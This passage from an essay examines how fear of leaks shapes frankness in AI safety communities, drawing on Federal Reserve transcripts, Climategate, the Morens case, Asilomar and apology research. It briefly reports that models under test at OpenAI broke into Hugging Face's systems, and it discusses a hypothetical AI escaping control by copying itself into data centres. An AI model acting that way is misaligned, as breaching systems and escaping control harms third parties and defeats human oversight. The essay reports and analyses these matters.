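To find the net effect, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence by how much other members later took up the topics she had raised, giving more weight to members who were themselves influential. After 1993, newcomers' influence over the next meeting's policy discussion rose by 1 to 6 per cent, depending on the method, and their influence on Greenspan rose by 2 to 12 per cent. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

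That conclusion may be too optimistic, because the committee often returned to the same topics, so a newcomer who echoed the current agenda would also appear to predict the next one. A second test avoids most of this problem by following topics from the economic discussion into the policy discussion of the same meeting. Newcomers' influence on the whole committee also rose in this test, by 2 to 7 per cent, but the evidence that they influenced Greenspan was weak. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that neither test shows whether the committee set better interest rates.

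Some of the argument may also have moved into private conversations. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) models a committee whose members want to look competent. Competent members tend to reach the same view, so open disagreement suggests that someone is less competent. If the public can read the transcript, members have a reason to settle their differences privately beforehand and then present a united front. If everyone joins these talks, they amount to a closed meeting, but if some members are left out, the committee decides with less information than a closed meeting would have given it.

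Swank and colleagues found the Fed's record broadly consistent with this, though private conversations leave little evidence. Greenspan is known to have visited other governors in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues dropped the governors from their sample and found stronger effects among the presidents of the regional Fed banks, who worked outside Washington and had fewer chances to talk to him informally. So the governors' private talks can't explain the main results, although the governors may still have settled some arguments in advance.

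People on a committee also hold back for reasons other than publicity. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2025) studied Fed meetings from 1966 to 1990, before the Fed agreed to publish word-for-word transcripts. It found that even in what Greenspan called "free discussion", members who dissented had less influence at later meetings.

### Why a research forum may differ

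Fed members knew that every word they said would be published five years later, and they could hope to impress some readers, which gave them a reason to prepare. A scientist writing an email faces a small chance that an opponent will publish the worst sentence in it. Nobody thoroughly researches every email to guard against that, and a well-sourced email offers no protection if the opponent quotes a different one. Fear of a leak should therefore improve preparation less than publication did at the Fed, while making people at least as cautious.

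An open forum such as LessWrong is closer to the Fed, since its members know that strangers can read everything, and many members want to look well informed. But forum members can also stop posting. Fed members had to attend meetings and say something, so researchers could count their questions before and after. Researchers can't count the awkward arguments that a student decides not to publish.

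The Bank of England has tried to get the benefits of publishing transcripts without harming discussion. Its rate-setters argue freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank promised to publish transcripts of the second day, after eight years, but not of the first. This works because the two days have different purposes, whereas a forum thread often mixes careful arguments with first reactions.

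### What scientists stopped writing down

The clearest evidence that scientists censor themselves comes from a dispute over public documents. In 2003 American conservatives circulated a list of health research grants on subjects such as sex and drug use, and called the grants a waste of taxpayers' money. The National Institutes of Health defended every grant and withdrew none. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later surveyed 82 of the scientists involved. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and a quarter said they had dropped whole topics from their research. About a tenth said the attack had made them more determined to finish and publicise the work.

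These scientists kept their funding, so being singled out seems to have been enough to change what many of them wrote. But Kempner relied on their own accounts, and people who felt strongly about the affair may have been more willing to answer. Changing a word in an application is also less serious than dropping a topic, since the research can still go ahead.

The evidence about climate scientists is mostly anecdotal. Phil Jones talked about deleting a file more than four years before his emails were published, so Britain's new freedom of information law alone was enough to make him think of hiding things. In 2025, Steven Koonin wanted to keep his group's messages away from the Energy Department, and the virologist Andrew Rambaut told his co-authors not to use email. Such messages show that some researchers changed where they wrote, but not how many, because we only know about the people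 whose messages became public anyway.

There is also some evidence that fear of exposure doesn't generally make people less frank. In 2012 a House of Commons committee reviewed seven years of the freedom of information law and could not conclude with any certainty that it had made officials less frank, although senior civil servants had told the committee that it had. They may have been right, but they had an interest in weakening the law.

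### David Morens and the private account

David Morens was a senior adviser to Anthony Fauci. In emails that House investigators published in 2024, he told correspondents that he preferred Gmail because of information requests. He also wrote that he had learned how to make messages disappear after a request arrived but before the search began. He apologised to Congress for how he had handled federal records.

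Prosecutors charged David Morens in April 2026 with conspiracy and concealing records. He pleaded guilty on 18 August to one conspiracy charge. HHS-OIG's *Former Senior NIAID Official Pleads Guilty to Charges* (2026) describes a scheme to evade information requests and federal record-keeping law in messages about coronavirus research grants. The maximum sentence is five years, and the judge set sentencing for 12 November, according to Associated Press' *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* (2026). His lawyer told NPR that Morens had taken responsibility (*Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records*, 2026).

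Morens admitted to hiding records, and his plea is not evidence about where COVID-19 came from. But people who already suspected a cover-up could now point to a real conspiracy conviction. The correspondence might have brought him some bad headlines if he had kept it on his official account. He committed a crime by moving it to Gmail, and Congress got the messages anyway.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

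On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes. The *Journal* said the three had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*).

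OpenAI said that an internal investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, and that the three dismissed researchers had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It added that safety teams see material that requires deep trust. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) attributes the dismissals to conversations on Signal and says the three had fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible to outsiders.

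The three answered in a public letter on 8 October. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site, and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. Korbak, the technical contact for that audit, said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it.

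OpenAI told Forlini that the three had clearly broken its rules, but it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. By 9 October it had not published its specific reasons. These accounts don't establish what the three shared, whether it was confidential, or whether OpenAI enforced the same rules against other staff. They also don't show that anyone chose Signal to hide something, since many people in the AI industry use it for ordinary conversation.

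The letter warned that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" and that colleagues were afraid to speak up. The three have an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff now say less. The warning is still plausible, because OpenAI has been so vague about the rule and the breach. If it had named them, other employees could avoid the same breach and keep talking to auditors. Without that information, a cautious employee will avoid auditors altogether. There was a similar case in 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He later said he had lost his job after sharing a safety document with outside researchers.

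OpenAI can reasonably argue that an outside audit depends on staff handling secrets properly, and that a firm that cannot trust its own safety team may give auditors less access. That would justify punishing a real leak, but it doesn't explain why the company left employees unsure about what counts as a leak.

### How privacy comes to look like concealment

People who fear exposure have good reasons to move to a channel that outsiders can't search. They can admit doubts and drop bad ideas there without an opponent watching. But if the conversation later becomes public, readers will ask why they moved, and will most likely guess that they had something to hide.

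How strongly disappearing messages suggest misconduct depends on how many honest groups use them too. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 research groups in 100 are hiding misconduct, and that 9 of these use disappearing messages. If 9 of the 90 honest groups also use them, half of the groups using them are guilty. If a few scandals then frighten another 36 honest groups into using them, only 9 in 54, or one in six, are guilty. Suspicion can therefore become less reliable as fear spreads. Readers who still think disappearing messages are unusual will keep suspecting everybody who uses them.

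When messages disappear, people can also lose the evidence they need to defend themselves. Keith Briffa's request for a "hard" case against a manuscript looked like an attempt to rig a decision until he produced the surrounding emails. The student who wrote to Twitter about "true content" looks much better in the full exchange than in Matt Taibbi's extract. If those messages had disappeared and one reader had kept a screenshot, the screenshot would be the only evidence left.

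Hidden channels also leave people out, as in Swank and colleagues' model. If experienced AI safety researchers moved their frankest arguments from open forums to private channels, newcomers would see the conclusions without the objections. Critics would still have the old posts, and a researcher who had since changed her mind in a private chat would have no public record of the change to show them.

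## What can AI safety communities do before and after exposure?

A community that talks about drastic strategies can discuss everything in public, move the sensitive parts to private channels, or stop considering such strategies. Members of LessWrong and the EA Forum have argued for all three. Whichever the community chooses, some messages will probably reach hostile readers, so how members write and how quickly they respond once messages are exposed also matter.

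### Discuss everything in public

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the best case for this policy. Its public strategy, as quoted in the LessWrong thread *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, is to be "direct and blunt and honest". The institute thinks audiences know when someone is manipulating them, and that only the "full unvarnished message" will persuade governments to take a step as large as halting AI development. It says many people at other organisations agree with it in private but give "the watered-down version" in public. If so, a leak could expose that difference at those organisations, and the institute has much less to fear from one.

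The same thread contains some evidence that bluntness works. The campaign group ControlAI sent unsolicited emails to British MPs and peers, got 60 meetings, and persuaded 20 of the people it met to sign a statement on extinction risk. Politicians who accept such a meeting are presumably more receptive than those who ignore the email, but the message evidently didn't deter all of them.

The main objection is that opponents can read everything too. One commenter said that working out a political strategy on an open forum would mean publishing "the source code of a deceptive strategy". Another replied that good politics doesn't need deception, which often backfires. That answers the first commenter's objection, but honest campaigns have secrets too. A group lobbying for a law has no reason to tell opposing lobbyists which legislators are wavering, and nobody should publish a colleague's medical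 history or an unpatched security flaw for the sake of openness.

### Move sensitive strategy to private channels

The best case for privacy is that people argue more freely without an audience, as the Federal Reserve's transcripts suggest. But private channels leak, and members of the AI safety community have been warned about this on their own forum.

In April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, a LessWrong administrator posted *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*. The administrator explained that a small team runs the site, often puts speed ahead of security, and does not consider itself "in the business of securely storing sensitive information". A breach could expose:

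- messages between users
- draft posts and comments, and earlier drafts of published posts
- deleted comments
- each member's votes, reading history and moderation record
- conversations with the site's built-in AI chat features.

Members mostly can't have this material erased. The administrator estimated that reliable deletion, including from backups, would take many months of engineering work. A team member added that there were probably "random old DB backups" on cloud drives or an old laptop.

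The team thought thieves would mostly want passwords and cryptocurrency keys, and one member put the chance of someone broadcasting users' private messages below 5 per cent. The pseudonymous writer Gwern thought this was complacent. He pointed out that some LessWrong members had gone on to important jobs, and cited the East Anglia emails as a warning of what fanatics could do with innocent messages. He proposed emailing users a copy of their old messages before deleting them from the site, and doing the same with any conversation left inactive for a year. Others did not want to lose their archives, and one suggested adopting the plan if other platforms began to leak.

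Nobody in the thread had good data on the probability. Gwern's plan still looks better than waiting for other sites to leak before deleting messages, because LessWrong could be among the first. His plan would leave copies in thousands of email accounts. He thought this was much safer than keeping them on LessWrong's server, but any recipient could still publish them.

Secrecy also does harm when nothing leaks. In the governance thread, a commenter described outsiders who notice AI safety people avoiding certain questions, "assume we're doing it for sinister reasons" and paint "their own monsters into that void". Privacy doesn't guarantee frankness either. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, has since left the private Slack of Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. Ngo thinks the field most needs a willingness to discuss honestly what the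 AI companies are doing. People who hope to work for those companies may be no more willing to discuss this honestly on Slack than on a public forum.

### Stop entertaining drastic strategies

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) gives the strongest reasons to drop plans for drastic action, although he doesn't mention pivotal acts. He calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its activities tend to increase its power, whatever its members' motives. Its members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students and try to keep some research secret. Outsiders can't check their motives, so they resist based on who would gain power.

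Ngo thinks the trouble starts when people believe it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well. In his view, they will want to control anyone who might spoil the plan, and when the attempt backfires, they worry more and seek more control. He recommends work that outsiders can see as legitimate, such as informing the public or preventing anyone from gaining too much power through AI. A pivotal act is nearly the opposite of such work. In the governance thread, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, called leaving such an act to an AI company "completely undemocratic" and argued for a treaty instead.

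An EA Forum member who posts as JWS had also noticed a loss of trust. JWS praised Ngo's post and wrote that AI safety had a "legitimacy problem". JWS suspected that this partly explained the mixed reception of safety tests that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is one reader's impression, and people may simply have disagreed about the tests.

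The field's insularity is another reason for caution, because a group that mostly talks to itself has trouble noticing which of its ideas sound monstrous to others. Celia Ford argued in Transformer that AI safety researchers had built their own intellectual world, leaving behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. One reader who runs an AI safety programme agreed that the field checks its assumptions too little. Another thought the criticism was a few years out of date, since training programmes now recruit widely and governments, universities and start-ups all do safety research. They could both be right, because the field has grown more varied, but much of the writing that critics quote dates from when it was smaller and more uniform.

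The main objection to this policy is that it leaves hard questions unanswered. If governments ever agree to limit AI, they will have to decide what to do about a country that cheats, and a community that refuses to think about force can't help them. The American ban on studying surrender shows how a subject can become taboo while remaining just as important. Banning a topic can also draw attention to it, as Yudkowsky found when he banned discussion of Roko's basilisk.

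A later reviewer on LessWrong gave Ngo's post a score of zero for a different reason. The reviewer argued that any issue that becomes prominent in American politics also becomes polarised, so better manners would not have prevented this for AI safety. The backlash of September 2026 fits this prediction. But a damaging quotation is most useful to opponents when an issue is polarised, so the reviewer's argument is not a good reason to be careless.

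These policies need not apply to every subject. A community could stop the kind of planning Critch complained about, over what a laboratory might do to its rivals, and still debate in public what governments might lawfully do. It could reserve private channels for matters such as personal information and security flaws, where it can explain the secrecy to outsiders.

### The Asilomar conference

Molecular biologists once held a frank argument about dangerous research in front of journalists. By 1974 they could join DNA from different species, and some feared they might create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. A committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether and how to resume them.

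*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the Asilomar conference's rules for reporters and recordings. The organisers invited 16 journalists, from publications including *The New York Times* and *Rolling Stone*, who agreed to file no stories until the conference ended. The organisers taped the sessions for an archive, and any speaker could ask them to stop the tape, though nobody did. Reporters could make their own recordings to help them write, but could not broadcast them.

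The scientists spoke frankly despite being watched. When one panel proposed strict rules, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson challenged its members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little. James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, now wanted to end it. On the last morning, all but four or five people accepted a statement that most work could resume under safeguards, while some experiments should still wait. The next day, a National Institutes of Health committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

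The press coverage was mostly respectful. The delay probably helped, because reporters heard how each quarrel ended before they wrote about it, and nobody could publish Watson's demand on Tuesday as the outcome. But the organisers had also picked the reporters, and the goodwill didn't last. Towns such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, were soon fighting over whether to allow the research, and Fredrickson, who ran the NIH during much of the dispute, describes half a decade of "recriminations and anxiety".

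Critics complain about who and what the Asilomar conference left out. Berg chose the guests, nearly all of them molecular biologists. During the meeting, a group called Science for the People circulated a letter insisting that decisions about the research "must not be made without public participation". Its signers included Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene, but the attendees never formally discussed the letter. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points to the absence of Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained how an enemy might use the technique. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* argues that the public debate after Asilomar moved from whether people should alter human nature to laboratory safety and regulation.

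AI safety researchers could copy the rules but choose the guests better. A meeting on how to enforce an AI treaty, for example, could include diplomats, military lawyers and some of the field's harshest critics, and reporters could publish everything when it ended. The embargo would be harder to keep now, because a promise from 16 journalists would not stop 150 participants from posting from their phones.

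### Habits that help before exposure

**AI safety communities can publish their doubts with their conclusions.** Opponents will quote a published doubt, but they can't present it as something the researchers hid. At Asilomar, the panel on animal viruses produced a two-page report. All but one member signed the first page, and the second was a dissent by Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, who wanted such experiments to wait until researchers had developed safer carriers for the DNA. A day later the panel issued a revised report that moved towards his position, and everyone signed it. Andersen and his co-authors, by contrast, left their later doubts about the COVID-19 paper on Slack.

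**Authors can label speculation.** LessWrong authors often begin with an "epistemic status" line, where they tell readers how much confidence to place in what follows. The administrator who wrote about hacking used one to admit they were not a security professional. Such a label helps people who read the page, but not those who see only a screenshot of a later paragraph. It would help more if authors also stated whether they were describing an option, recommending it or preparing to carry it out.

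**Communities can state their limits on violence before any attack happens.** A statement that appears only afterward looks like damage control. The statement should rule out violence by individuals, whether or not the violence would work, as PauseAI's did. It also has to be accurate about the use of force by governments. Someone who wants a treaty backed by airstrikes can't honestly claim to oppose all force, and opponents would soon notice the contradiction.

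**Forums should moderate threats and keep a record of them.** Moderators need to know in advance who decides whether a post is a threat and when to call the police. They should hide a threatening post rather than delete it, since PauseAI's moderator began deleting messages that investigators might have needed. LessWrong already keeps deleted comments. Keeping deleted posts makes a breach worse, but a forum can keep evidence of threats for longer than it keeps its members' old private chats.

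**Groups can prepare to release full threads quickly.** A complete record can clear people, as it did Keith Briffa, and help expose forgeries. Gwern remarked that many of the "Epstein emails" widely shared on social media weren't real. But a thread belongs to everyone in it, and reaching six co-authors for permission can take days. A group could agree beforehand that if an outsider publishes part of an exchange, any member may publish the rest after removing personal details about other people. This won't help if the full thread is as bad as the extract, as with Phil Jones's request to delete emails, but then the public has a good reason to see the thread.

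### Rewriting the sentence that people will quote

Suppose a forum member wants to discuss an AI that has escaped its developer's control and copied itself into data centres across a country. An invented first draft might read:

> We should black out the whole country. People would die, but far fewer than if the AI got away. (Obviously I mean the government should do it, as a last resort, with the hospitals on backup power.)

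An opponent needs only the first sentence. "We" sounds like the members of the forum, "should" sounds like a plan, and a screenshot can easily leave out the brackets. Writing "wild speculation" at the top would not change any of this. A safer version puts the conditions in the sentence itself:

> Only an elected government acting under emergency law, with hospitals on backup power, could be justified in blacking out a country to stop an escaped AI, and I'm not sure even that would be justified.

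The government is now the subject of the sentence, and the conditions come before the blackout. An opponent can still quote "blacking out a country", but has to write a new sentence around those words, and anyone who looks up the original will see what was left out.

The rewrite also changes the argument. The author originally claimed, without any estimate, that a blackout would save lives overall, and now admits doubt. That is an improvement only if the author is unsure. An author who still believes the original claim should give the reasons for it, because hiding the belief would create a gap between what the author thinks privately and says publicly.

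Careful wording doesn't always prevent distortion. Yudkowsky's sentence in *Time* included the word "rogue", but opponents still turned it into "bombing datacenters". People also couldn't think aloud if they had to qualify every sentence. It makes sense to save that effort for the sentence a hostile reader would quote, and a friend outside the community can probably find it faster than the author can.

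### The first day

When the climate emails appeared, the University of East Anglia and the scientists at RealClimate responded very differently. In its first statement, which RealClimate reproduced on 20 November 2009, the university said it "cannot currently confirm that all of this material is genuine", and that it had taken the server out of operation and called the police. This was reasonable for a first day, but journalists were still complaining about the university's silence the following year. *Journalists criticise science community's handling of 'Climategate' affair* quotes James Randerson of *The Guardian*, who said the press office "offered nothing at all", even to people sympathetic to the scientists. Richard Black of the BBC thought researchers had been "underprepared for all facets" of the scandal.

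RealClimate's scientists published an explanation of "trick" and "hide the decline" the same day, 20 November, and one of them answered questions below the post. Some readers thanked them, including one who had heard about the emails from colleagues who doubted global warming and was glad to have a quick reply from somebody close to the facts. Most of these readers already trusted the blog, though, so their thanks are weak evidence of how well the post worked on anyone else.

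Replying so quickly led to mistakes. The post called it "completely appropriate" to leave the later tree-ring data out of the plot, but the Russell review found Jones's graph misleading because he didn't explain to readers what he had done. The post also didn't mention Jones's request to delete emails, which a reader raised about twenty minutes after the first comment. A better reply would have explained the tree-ring data, admitted that the graph needed a caption, and said that the deletion request looked bad and the authors couldn't defend it.

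### Apology, denial and silence

Whether an apology restores trust seems to depend on what people think went wrong. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 business students a video of a job interview. The recruiter tells an accountant that her former employer said she once filed a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules (a failure of competence), and others that she had done it on purpose (a failure of integrity). She then either took the blame, apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics for the accusation.

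In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent. The table gives their average ratings of her integrity on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Accusation | Ruling | After apology | After denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules | None | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Cheated on purpose | None | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Didn't know the rules | Guilty | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Cheated on purpose | Guilty | 2.6 | 2.7 |
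| Didn't know the rules | Innocent | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Cheated on purpose | Innocent | 3.4 | 5.3 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how people judge competence and honesty. Even a skilled accountant makes mistakes, so one error is weak evidence of incompetence, and a promise to do better is believable. But people assume that only a dishonest accountant cheats, so they take a single admission of cheating as proof of dishonesty.

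This seems to reward lying, which worried the researchers. When the ruling found that the accountant had cheated, students thought her no less honest for having denied it. But they were much less willing to hire her, rating her 2.8 out of 7 after a denial and 4.1 after an apology. Researchers whose messages are already online are usually in the same position as the accountant once she was found to have cheated, because anyone can compare a denial with the messages.

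The accountant had filed the same faulty return in every version, and only the explanation changed. After an exposure, opponents usually allege dishonesty while defenders blame clumsy wording, so a vague "we're sorry" can sound like an admission of dishonesty. Jones could truthfully have apologised for the missing explanation on his graph and, in the same statement, denied inventing any temperatures. He could not have done the same over the deleted emails, because a truthful answer meant admitting a failure of integrity, and the experiments suggest that this admission would have hurt him.

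In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) used participants from two countries to test replies in which an accused person would neither confirm nor deny the charge. They concluded that such replies combine the weaknesses of apology and denial, because they neither reject an accusation of dishonesty nor promise to fix a mistake. An organisation that can't yet discuss the substance, for example because lawyers or the police are involved, can at least confirm which messages are real and say when it will answer.

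Neither the apology nor the denial fully repaired the damage. In a pilot study, the accountant's integrity rating fell from 5.1 to 2.1 when students heard that she had cheated, and in the main experiment a denial brought it back only to 4.4. The students were judging an invented stranger and had no political stake in the answer. An AI safety group would also be answering for many people, some of whom it had never met, and the experiments didn't test whether the public accepts an apology from one member on behalf of the rest.
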